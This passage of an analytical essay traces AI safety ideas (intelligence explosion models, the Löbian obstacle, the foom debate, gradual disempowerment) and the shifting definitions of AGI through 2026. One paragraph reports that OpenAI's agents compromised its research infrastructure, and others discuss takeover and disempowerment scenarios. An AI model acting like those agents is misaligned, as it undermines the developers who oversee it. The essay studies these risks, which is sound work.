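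The best reply concerns research getting harder. If machines do the research, the workforce also grows with every improvement, and what matters is which grows faster. Modellers use a number *r*, which says how many times software doubles in quality when the total research done on it doubles. Suppose that doubling software quality also doubles the amount of research the machines do:

- If r = 1.2, each doubling needs about 78 percent more research than the one before. The workforce has doubled, however, so it takes only 89 percent as long, and infinitely many doublings fit into about nine times the length of the first.
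- If r = 0.7, each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last, and growth slows.

In the growth equation dI/dt = kIᵖ, this makes *p* equal to 2 − 1/r. An *r* above 1 therefore means a *p* above 1, so an explosion is possible even with diminishing returns. Thorstad's chip example suggests a high *r*. Effort rose eighteenfold, which is a little over four doublings, while transistor counts doubled about 21 times, or roughly five times for each doubling of effort. This doesn't settle whether an explosion would happen, because transistor counts don't measure intelligence and chip factories take years to build, even with better designers.

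The economists Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu made a similar case for the whole economy and found that explosive growth was hard to avoid even under cautious assumptions. FAI's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that their result depends on the large assumption that new knowledge spills over fast enough to cancel the diminishing returns to machines and other inputs.

Thorstad's evidence on hardware also depends on how progress is measured. He cites a survey in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains on measures including chess and Go ratings. But those ratings are logarithmic. Every extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so a linear gain in rating could count as exponential progress. Intelligence has no agreed unit, which weakens confident claims on both sides. Thorstad is still right that nobody has shown the growth would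 continue through many orders of magnitude.

### Choosing goals in advance

Expecting a jump did not by itself lead to safety research. Thorstad recalls that the young Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute to hasten the singularity, which he saw as a solution to the world's ills. He turned to safety after he stopped assuming that a smarter mind would have good goals. A jump would leave no time for corrections, so the makers of the first self-improving machine would have to get its goals right before switching it on. Yudkowsky called this work "Friendly AI", a name that "alignment" later replaced.

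Writing a machine's goals down directly looked hopeless, because a machine told to make people smile might paralyse their faces into smiles. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed a less direct method, coherent extrapolated volition. The machine would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and would act where those wishes agreed. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so a machine that understood what he wanted would give him box B.

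Nobody knew how to compute such wishes for all of humanity, and people's ideals might diverge as they learned more. The project looks necessary only if developers expect a single chance to set a machine's goals. If they could watch the machine for decades and correct it, they could start with modest goals and amend them.

### The Löbian obstacle

If a machine with good goals rewrites itself, each new version also has to keep those goals. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff tried to describe a machine that could prove its successors safe, but found that a theorem the logician Martin Löb had published in 1955 was an obstacle.

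A machine that controls a dam might be allowed to press a button only after proving that doing so is safe. To hand over control to a faster successor with the same rule and the same axioms, it would need a general guarantee that whatever the successor proves safe is safe. It can't check each button press in advance, because if it could, it would not need a successor. Since the successor uses the same axioms, the machine would have to prove that its own axioms never lead to a false conclusion.

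By Löb's theorem, no consistent set of axioms strong enough to do arithmetic can prove that everything it proves is true. If the axioms prove that a particular statement is true whenever it is provable, they also prove the statement itself. Suppose that pressing a red button floods a valley. A machine that trusted all its own proofs would accept "if I can prove the red button is safe, then it is safe". By Löb's theorem, it could then prove that the button is safe, and it would be free to press it.

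The machine can avoid this problem by giving its successor weaker axioms, which it can prove sound. But each successor has to do the same, so abilities shrink over the generations, when the goal was for them to grow.

The obstacle is remote from engineering because real AI systems do not act on proofs. Neither do people, who hire colleagues they can't prove reliable. Those who defended work on the obstacle saw it as a sign that nobody had a sound theory of how a mind could trust a smarter version of itself, even in the simplest case. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI avoided part of the problem with a method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. A reasoner using this method can come to trust its own future estimates, though the method is far too slow to run in practice.

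### Theory before experiments

A sudden jump also makes experiments less useful. A weak system may behave well only because it is too weak to do otherwise, so if it becomes far more capable within days, its earlier behavior is poor evidence of how it will act. Researchers who expect such a jump have a reason to look for principles that hold at any level of ability.

Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein wrote MIRI's 2014 technical agenda, later titled *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. They asked how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent itself, how it should choose between actions, and how it should handle mathematical facts it hasn't had time to work out. The agenda also covered how a machine could learn human values and how to design one that does not resist correction, a property called corrigibility.

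One part of the agenda, "Vingean reflection", is about trusting an agent whose actions one cannot predict. Soares and Fallenstein thus treated Vinge's event horizon as a problem in logic, and the Löbian obstacle is one of its difficulties.

Some of this work was relevant whether or not a sudden jump was expected. Philosophers would be interested in a theory of how agents should decide anyway, and the limits set by Löb's theorem would still apply to a machine that rewrote itself over thirty years. Expecting a jump mostly affected researchers' priorities. If researchers believe that a safety method must work on the first attempt and that early experiments are misleading, abstract mathematics seems more urgent than testing the systems already in use.

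### Hanson, Yudkowsky and the speed of takeoff

In late 2008, on their shared blog *Overcoming Bias*, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about whether to expect a sudden jump in machine intelligence. The exchange became known as the foom debate, after Yudkowsky's word for the jump. Yudkowsky thought that a small team might find the decisive insights and that its machine could then outgrow the rest of the world. His main evidence was the human brain, which differs from a chimpanzee's by a modest increase in size and a few million years of evolution, yet only humans went to the Moon. He also argued that a machine that could rewrite its own way of thinking would have an advantage that evolution never had.

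Hanson allowed that growth could become very fast, but he doubted that one project could keep it to itself. Farming and industry had each sped up the economy enormously, yet no single farm or factory took over the world, because others copied or bought the new methods. In his view, intelligence consists mostly of many tools and pieces of knowledge, and an AI project would do better to trade for these than to invent them all. In 2009 he argued that people should care more about keeping good laws, such as secure property rights, than about giving machines the right values.

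Later events partly supported both Hanson and Yudkowsky. Today's models learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and several rival companies sell systems of similar ability, which is closer to what Hanson expected. But general learning methods did far better than hand-entered knowledge, an approach Hanson had some sympathy for. That result fits Yudkowsky's belief in the importance of architecture.

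The best-known case for a gradual change is *Takeoff speeds* (2018) by Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI. He called a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, compared with roughly 3 percent now, so even a slow takeoff would be faster than the world economy has ever grown.

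His main argument was that people will build a slightly worse version of any powerful system first. If AI that transforms the economy in a year is possible, somewhat weaker AI that transforms it in four years should arrive earlier, because many companies will be looking for it. He thought the leap from chimpanzees to humans was a poor guide, since evolution was not selecting for the ability to build technology, while AI developers will select for it.

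An invention can be useless until its last part is added. Christiano considered this possibility and thought it unlikely for AI. Yudkowsky also objected in later exchanges that regulation could keep AI from transforming the economy until it was already far ahead in the laboratory. In that case, people would get no warning from economic growth figures.

| | Sudden jump | Gradual takeoff |
|---|---|---|
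| When goals must be right | Before the first self-improving system starts | Developers can correct them with each release |
| Value of tests on current systems | Low | High, since the next system will be similar |
| Who holds power afterwards | Probably one project or machine | Many companies and states |
| Research it favours | Specifying values, theory of self-modification, theory of agents | Learning from human feedback, monitoring, law and coordination |

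Christiano's own work shows the difference. In 2017 he and colleagues trained a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking a person to make about 900 comparisons between pairs of short video clips. Researchers could try the method, watch it fail and improve it, though it proves nothing about superhuman machines. The method later became a standard part of training chatbots.

### Risks that need no jump

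Anyone who expects everything important to happen at once, in a sudden takeoff, will tend to treat earlier harms as minor and neglect damage that builds up slowly. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls the familiar scenario, in which a superintelligent machine abruptly causes extinction or permanent collapse, "decisive" risk. In "accumulative" risk, many smaller harms, such as manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and economic disruption, weaken societies until a shock they would once have survived makes them collapse.

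*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose power slowly, without a sudden shock. Governments and markets serve people partly because they depend on them. States need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. If AI replaces people in these roles, institutions lose their practical reasons to respond to them. A government that gets its revenue from AI companies might become less responsive to its citizens, as some oil-rich states are, because it no longer needs their taxes. This could happen even if every step is profitable and popular and each AI system does exactly what its owner asks.

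So Friendly AI would not be enough to prevent this. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that voters could act on the danger even if well-aligned AI advisers helped them see it, because any company or state that holds back loses ground to competitors.

Thorstad's critique also applies to these slower scenarios. He argues that without a jump, anyone predicting an existential catastrophe has more to prove. Rival powers have time to react, the machines have no overwhelming abilities, and later generations may be better placed to deal with the problem. Kasirzadeh and Kulveit answer the first two points by arguing that the danger lies in institutions instead of in one very powerful machine, but it remains hard to show that the damage would be permanent.

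### Measuring self-improvement

By 2025 researchers were trying to estimate the speed of a takeoff. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden at Forethought, a research group in Oxford, modelled a software intelligence explosion, in which AI does all AI research and improves the software without more chips. Their central estimate of *r*, a measure of the returns to software research, was about 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They put the chance of fitting more than three years of progress into one year at roughly 60 percent, and the chance of fitting in more than ten years at about 20 percent.

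Their estimate changes with how much AI research relies on computing power. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) fitted data from AI companies in two ways. In one, extra researchers could make up for a shortage of chips, and in the other they couldn't, because the experiments that mattered had to be as large as the newest models.

In 2026 companies began to publish measurements of how much AI contributes to its own development. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking the share of research that AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February, and did none of it fully autonomously. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported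 in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and had a separate Claude model rate how automated they were. The estimate therefore depends on a Claude model's ratings of Claude's contribution.

OpenAI looked at how often its agents succeed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that its research staff used 3.1 working days of agent effort for every working day of human labour. People still set the priorities, and over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. In November a second instalment, *Research acceleration* (2026) from OpenAI, had the subtitle "The jagged frontier". EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives its main results:

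| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These are estimated shares of tasks that agents finished without human help. Success also varied by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

The companies' counts of how much work AI does have risen steeply, and outside evidence is consistent with this. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models were also getting harder to measure. But none of this gives a value for *r*. An intelligence explosion depends on how much each round of work speeds up the next, which the companies' counts don't measure.

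Anthropic and Redwood Research already disagree about Thorstad's bottlenecks, specifically how much it helps to speed up researchers when experiments still have to wait for chips. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 research staff how much more they produced with its newest model than without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the true figure was probably somewhat lower. Anthropic also estimated that doubling its overall progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the one it saw. Redwood Research doubts this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* and guesses that making researchers about five times faster would be enough to double progress.

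Events that year also tested the idea that developers would get no warning. In July OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down part of its training system and, for two weeks, stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on the newest models it meant to release. The computing power used for such training fell sharply. In August it put further restrictions on its Astra model, and within a week the computing power used for this kind of training on Astra-class models had fallen by 59 percent. Work on other models took up about 85 percent of the difference, so the total amount of this training stayed almost unchanged, unlike in July. OpenAI did get a warning and act on it, but noticing a mild failure does not guarantee that developers would notice a worse one in time.

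OpenAI wrote in September that it did not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. At the same time, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

### The word or the argument

The order of events suggests that Good's argument mattered more than the word "singularity", which Vinge applied to machines only later. The Singularity Institute, despite its name, described its purpose as making the consequences of the intelligence explosion good. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper on Löb's theorem came out in 2013, the year the institute became MIRI, and the research continued for years afterwards. Fisher and Severini, who criticize the whole tradition in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), also think the ideas outlasted the vocabulary. In their account,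 the singularity movement went out of fashion, but people who avoided its language, including Bostrom, kept some of its assumptions about history.

But the argument that machines can design better machines did not determine the research agenda either. Good used it to urge people to build the machine early, the young Yudkowsky used it to argue for hurrying, and the older Yudkowsky used it to insist on solving the problem of goals first. The argument also doesn't establish that improvement would be fast, and it was the expected speed that made advance specification and pure theory look so urgent. That expectation comes partly from Good's word "explosion", which suggests that everything happens at once. A reader who accepts that machines can design better machines may accept the timing too. If a label influenced this research, it was more likely "intelligence explosion" than "singularity".

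Both phrases now compete with "recursive self-improvement", or RSI, the term the companies mostly use, which describes the loop without specifying its speed. In May 2026 Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) still used "Intelligence explosion" as a headline, for an article in which Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gave a better than 60 percent chance that an AI would fully train its successor by the end of 2028. By June the Japanese company Sakana AI had opened an RSI Lab, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*, while sceptics pointed out that coding agents that follow human instructions are far from a machine that improves itself. Writing about OpenAI's September report, the programmer Simon Willison likewise called RSI "their new AGI" (Willison, 2026).

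The meaning of the new term is already broadening. Anthropic uses it for a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and wrote in June that "we are not there yet". By then, OpenAI had reported early signs of it in its existing systems.

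## How AGI went from a book title to a company goal

### Gubrud's paper on future wars

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), a paper about war. Gubrud worried about tiny machines that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves, and about AI that could replace people. He used "advanced artificial general intelligence" to mean AI systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, and that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it. They also had to be usable in essentially any part of industrial or military operations that would otherwise need a human mind, from running a mine to planning a battle. They did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain.

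Gubrud thought that people had slowed the Cold War arms race because they get tired, make mistakes and resist being sent into senseless wars. Software could be copied, whereas a person needs twenty years of education, and a fully automated war machine would follow orders without delay. Two rivals of roughly equal strength would then each have a reason to arm first, and perhaps to strike first. He proposed arms control with intrusive inspections, a treaty against weapons in orbit and, eventually, a single international security system. He had read Vinge on the singularity, but he was more frightened of a war with superhuman technology on both sides.

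So the first paper to use the term was about the dangers of AI, and it called for diplomacy. It did not propose research on giving machines the right goals, which Yudkowsky's institute later made its central problem. This counts against the idea that the phrase "general intelligence" leads researchers to any one kind of risk. But hardly anyone seems to have adopted the term from Gubrud, and the people who made it popular came up with it independently.

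### The search for a title

Around 2002, Goertzel and Pennachin were editing a book on attempts to build AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title was "Real AI". Goertzel knew the title would annoy people, since a program that does one thing well is also real AI. He emailed friends for other ideas, and Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel (2011) recalls that he didn't love the phrase but soon decided it was better than the alternatives. A few years later someone told him about Gubrud's paper, and the two men eventually met at the second AGI conference.

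Kurzweil was using "strong AI" for much the same thing, but Goertzel and Pennachin objected to the term for two reasons. It implied that existing systems were weak, which seemed needlessly insulting to the people who had built them and wasn't true of Deep Blue at chess. The term also already had a meaning in philosophy, where John Searle had used it for the claim that a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one.

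Goertzel liked that "AGI" built on the familiar "AI" and echoed the "g factor", the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure. But he had doubts about all three words. "Artificial" suggested a mere tool. "General" was an exaggeration, because every real system is better at some problems than at others. "Intelligence" had many definitions, of which Legg and the AI theorist Marcus Hutter had collected more than 70. Goertzel kept the term because it was catching on.

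### A name for researchers who had kept quiet

Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) wrote in *Artificial general intelligence* that their kind of work "has not been given a name before". They distinguished it from "run-of-the-mill" AI research by its explicit aim of engineering general intelligence in the short term. They contrasted it with "narrow AI", meaning programs for particular tasks. "Narrow" is easier for researchers to accept than "weak" or the implication that their work is not real AI, since a specialist in speech recognition could agree that the work was narrow and still be proud of it.

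Wanting to build general intelligence was bad for a researcher's reputation. Goertzel later told MIRI's director, Muehlhauser, how the field formed (*Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, 2013). At a first workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006, he realised how many AI researchers secretly hoped to build general intelligence, and that some had secret projects. The first full conference was held at the University of Memphis in 2008, and the series became annual. The conferences gave these researchers somewhere to present their work, and a label that sounded like a branch of AI rather than a criticism of AI. Goertzel and co-authors, some from companies such as IBM, then published an article on AGI in *AI Magazine*, a mainstream periodical.

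Raising money was part of the plan from the start. Goertzel said that a main goal had been to make it easier to attract funds and volunteers for his own projects. His collaborator Bruce Klein, whose chief interest was human immortality, had struggled to find investors, so he decided to raise the profile of the whole subject first. The founders were knowingly following the pattern that the sociologists of expectations described, but on a small budget, and they paid for the first workshop themselves.

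Goertzel believed his community-building had a serious impact, but he admitted that nobody could know how AI would have developed without it. He also said that the interest had been "waiting to happen" when he began. On that account, the term AGI mostly brought together people who already had the ambition.

The term also left the method open. Earlier discussions of human-level AI had tended to tie the goal to one approach, such as formal logic, and Goertzel wanted conferences that welcomed every approach. He gave MIRI similar advice when it was trying to start a field of Friendly AI. He doubted that the name would catch on, but he was more concerned that MIRI had stated the problem as making sure the first self-improving machines would be friendly to humans and stay that way. He said that wording had "a strong bias toward certain directions of research" and would put off people who had useful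 ideas about AI and human extinction but did not think in terms of self-improving machines.

### DeepMind and the OpenAI charter

Legg took the goal into industry in 2010, when he founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. The company has described its long-term aim as solving intelligence by developing more general problem-solving systems, "known as artificial general intelligence". *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) quotes this statement as an example of companies presenting a choice about the future as a technical aim.

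OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, says that OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This differed from Goertzel's use of the term. His field had emphasized breadth and flexibility, and an AGI in his sense could be about as clever as an average person. Under the charter's definition, an AGI must outperform people, and it is judged on work that somebody will pay for.

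One of the safety commitments in OpenAI's charter depends on what counts as AGI. OpenAI promises to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shares OpenAI's values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building AGI first. The promise is meant to prevent a race that leaves no time for precautions. But there is no agreed test for AGI, so outsiders can't easily tell when a rival is close enough for the promise to apply.

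### The Microsoft clause

The definition gained legal force when Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019. Willison (2026) traces the wording through OpenAI's announcements in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to pay for research. Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison points out that companies signing such an agreement need a more concrete definition than the charter's.

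In December 2024, the news site The Information reported on an undisclosed agreement from the previous year that tied the definition of AGI to profit. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this as an addition to a test much like the one in OpenAI's charter, so the systems also had to outperform people at most commercially valuable work. OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

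Accountants can apply a profit test, but it doesn't measure intelligence. A machine that outperformed every scientist could fail the test if it cost too much to run. The test also favoured Microsoft, because it kept the company's rights in place until investors had received their returns, however capable the systems became.

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft changed the procedure so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). Verification would end Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue. It would also end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise expire in 2030. Microsoft's rights to models and products would run until 2032 in any case, and now covered models built after AGI, with "appropriate safety guardrails" that the published terms did not define.

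While the clause lasted, a declaration of AGI by OpenAI would have been a performative utterance in Austin's original sense. Like "I do" at a wedding, it would itself have changed people's rights, though from October 2025 it would have needed the panel's agreement to take effect. No other use of the labels in this history is as close to Austin's example.

The two companies said in February 2026 that the contractual definition and process were unchanged, but in April they gave up both without having had to settle what AGI was. Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's revenue payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap, and that its own licence would be non-exclusive and run through 2032. Willison inferred from this wording that the AGI clause no longer applied, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reported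 that the deal had eliminated it. The immediate reason for the negotiations was that OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon's cloud, which Microsoft thought might breach their contract.

### "Welcome to the AGI era"

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. At the press briefing, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but he left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified. He ended with "Welcome to the AGI era", as Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Days earlier, Altman had said on a podcast that AGI was "a very poorly defined term" and that he would call it "an irrelevant marketing term", according to Hermes's (2026) blog post, *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era*.

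The two statements conflict less than they seem to. Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, he answered that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took this to mean that AGI had become a marketing term that OpenAI could use without any downside. The announcement had no legal effect in September, though a year earlier it would have started a dispute over Microsoft's rights.

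Whether Astra was AGI also had little to do with how OpenAI handled the model's dangers. Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the "critical" level for cybersecurity under its preparedness framework, its rules for dangerous abilities. A model at that level may be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance from a person. OpenAI had slowed the release to add safety tests once it saw that Astra might reach the threshold, and it restricted the strongest cyber abilities to a small group of trusted testers. It would have had the same reasons for these steps if nobody had thought Astra was AGI.

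### Four definitions applied to three systems

Whether Brockman was right depends on the definition. Besides Gubrud's and the charter's, two later ones were attempts to make AGI measurable.

Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Legg, proposed *Levels of AGI* in 2023. They separated how broad a system's abilities are from how good it is, and graded performance in five levels:

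1. Emerging: equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better.
2. Competent: at least as good as the median skilled adult.
3. Expert: at least as good as the top 10 percent of skilled adults.
4. Virtuoso: at least as good as the top 1 percent.
5. Superhuman: better than every person.

To count as general at a given level, a system has to perform at that level across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues thought level 2 was closest to what most people had meant by AGI, and that no public system had reached it as of 2023.

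In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took ten abilities from psychological research on intelligence and weighted them equally: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. An AGI would score 100 percent. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent, but both got zero for storing long-term memories.

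The charter's test is harder to apply, because nobody has measured AI on most of the economy's work. The nearest substitute is the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. Anthropic published results for Astra and its own models in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, its November 2026 announcement.

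| Definition | Deep Blue (chess computer, 1997) | GPT-3 (language model, 2020) | GPT-6 Astra (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gubrud | No | No: some general knowledge, but too unreliable to replace people | Not shown for "essentially any" industrial or military operation |
| OpenAI charter | No | No | No, if the Remote Labor Index is a fair guide: about 21% |
| *Levels of AGI* | Narrow, level 4 | General, level 1 at most | General, and at level 2 or above on many tasks, but perhaps not on most |
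| Hendrycks and colleagues | Close to 0% | Probably below GPT-4's 27% | Later than the paper, in which GPT-5 scored 57% |

Morris and colleagues rated Deep Blue level 4 among narrow systems. Apart from that rating and the published percentages, the entries are judgements about what each system could do.

Astra's score on the Remote Labor Index is especially a problem for a claim based on the charter, because the index requires only work as good as a professional's, whereas the charter requires better work. The index's remote projects also exclude all the physical jobs that a language model cannot do. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent, about twice Astra's score but still below 50 percent. However, the index includes a lot of design, video and architecture, so it is not a representative sample of work. The best agent scored only 2.5 percent in October 2025, so this conclusion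 may soon be out of date.

Astra scored nearly full marks on other tests. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, reports 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and 98.6 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how well AI copes with unfamiliar problems. He warns against comparing the ARC-AGI-3 score directly with other models' scores, because OpenAI ran Astra inside its own supporting software. NVIDIA had reached 100 percent on the public part of the same test in August by running a model inside different supporting software. These scores therefore partly measure the software, and a definition of AGI would have to specify whether that software counts as part of the machine.

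People who agree about what a model can do still disagree about whether to call it AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google tells Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that AGI arrived with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but could attempt almost anything a person could put into words. A pocket calculator, by contrast, is superhuman but narrow. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, thinks today's models don't qualify, because a truly intelligent system would not have to read the whole internet to learn. Goertzel has used Astra and finds that it works faster than he does but lacks a creative spark and does nothing he couldn't do himself.

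Musser notes that many people now use "AGI" for what Goertzel's circle would have called superintelligence. This matters for research on risk because someone who hears that AGI is two years away may imagine a machine as capable as a competent office worker or one that could overpower governments, and would prepare very differently for each.

### What the definitions disagree about

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues sorted the disagreements in their 2024 paper. They found eight dimensions on which accounts of AGI or human-level AI differ:

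| Dimension | The choice |
|---|---|
| Embodiment | Whether physical tasks count, such as making coffee in a stranger's kitchen |
| Measurability | Whether the definition has to be testable in practice |
| Processes or outcomes | Whether the machine must work like a human mind or only get results, and which results |
| Sociality | Whether to test a machine alone or among other agents |
| Instrumental reason | Whether intelligence includes judging which goals are worth pursuing |
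| Tasks and benchmarks | Which abilities weigh most, for example language or logic |
| Generality | How broad the abilities have to be |
| Use of *g* | Whether to look for a single underlying factor, as in human IQ research |

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that facts alone can't settle these choices, because each one depends on what somebody considers worth building. The charter, for instance, implies that unpaid work matters less. Even wanting a common measure involves values. *Levels of AGI* was supposed to help people compare models, measure progress and assess risks, but the best scale for progress may be a poor one for risk. Astra's launch supports their point, because OpenAI's decision to delay the model depended on a single ability, breaking into computer systems, which would barely affect an average over all human skills.

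The choice about instrumental reason bears most directly on AI safety. Many AI researchers define intelligence as skill at achieving any goal. On that definition, a brilliant machine could devote itself to making paperclips, and somebody has to give it better goals. If intelligence included judging goals, researchers might instead try to build machines that can question their instructions, and ask when those machines should be allowed to refuse. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are right that these are different projects. But changing the definition would not remove the first danger, because a machine that skillfully pursued the wrong goal would be just as dangerous if people stopped calling it intelligent.

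### Whether AGI is a good goal for research

A year later a larger group went further. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that talk of AGI makes it harder for researchers to choose good goals, and list six traps that it aggravates:

- Illusion of consensus: people share a term and wrongly assume that they share a goal.
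- Supercharging bad science: vague concepts and loose experiments produce claims that nobody can refute.
- Presuming value-neutrality: researchers present political or ethical choices as technical ones.
- Goal lottery: luck or incentives lead a field to adopt a goal that has too little merit of its own.
- Generality debt: developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for, and have more work to do later.
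- Normalized exclusion: the people and disciplines with relevant knowledge have no say in the goals.

The Microsoft contract is a good example of the first trap. The public could read one definition of AGI in the charter, while investors had documents with another. The paper itself uses the $100 billion test as an example of exclusion, because a profit threshold leaves out what most communities need from AI.

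The paper is weaker, however, as evidence that the label changed research. Most of the problems it describes are common in AI research that has nothing to do with AGI. Researchers chase top benchmark scores because they bring publications and prestige, and facial recognition systems made racist errors even though nobody was building them to achieve general intelligence. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues claim only that AGI makes these problems worse, which is plausible, but they do not compare research done under the label with similar research done without it.

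They propose stating goals precisely, pursuing many of them at once and letting more people help choose them. They reject keeping AGI as the goal and defining it better, though they admit they can't rule out that this would work. They argue that people usually want AGI as a goal because it unifies the field, which conflicts with having many goals. They also think people attach so many hopes and fears to the word that a careful definition would not prevent hype.

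Another reply is that AGI is a vague goal but still a useful one. In June 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compared it to the destination of a road trip, which can give direction from far enough away even if it is vague. A driver leaving New York for California can head west for days without choosing a city.

This defence of the term seems right about the early years. In 2002 "general" was enough to distinguish Goertzel's contributors from people building chess programs, and a precise definition would probably have split a small group that disagreed about almost everything else. The defence is weaker in 2026, when AGI is close and the four definitions describe different systems. Forecasters who use different definitions will give different dates, and nobody could say when a safety rule that takes effect "at AGI" would start. OpenAI needed a more exact threshold to decide when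 and to whom to release Astra, and it used one for cybersecurity.

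## Treating general intelligence as one mind

The phrase "an AGI" suggests one agent with one level of ability and one set of goals. The definitions don't require this. Gubrud's definition and the one in OpenAI's charter are both about "systems", in the plural. The singular runs together four separate claims:

1. AI will be able to do a very wide range of tasks.
2. A single quantity measures how intelligent it is.
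3. The abilities will belong to one agent that pursues one set of goals.
4. One such agent, or whoever controls it, will end up with more power than everyone else.

A system can do many kinds of work without having a single level of ability, a single set of goals or power over a society. A large hospital does a very wide range of work, but no single number measures its ability, its staff want different things, and it doesn't govern the country.

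### Intelligence as one number

Legg, who had suggested the name AGI to Goertzel, also helped give the second claim its most exact form. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) reviewed psychologists' definitions of intelligence and condensed them into one, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", which they then turned into a formula.

In their set-up, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. An environment can be a game of chess, a maze or a series of coin tosses, and the total reward from any one of them can't exceed 1. The agent's universal intelligence is

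Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V is the total reward the agent can expect there. The sum covers every environment of this kind that a computer could simulate. K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a short loop prints it, while a random string of the same length has a very high K.

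Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. Legg and Hutter needed some unequal weighting, because equal weights can't be spread over infinitely many environments. They chose this one because they considered it intelligent to prefer simple explanations. Most people who see 2, 4, 6, 8 expect 10 next, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

A toy case with only two environments shows how the weighting works:

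| | Simple environment (K = 3) | Complex environment (K = 10) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1/8 = 0.125 | 1/1,024 ≈ 0.001 | |
| Agent A's expected reward | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1125 |
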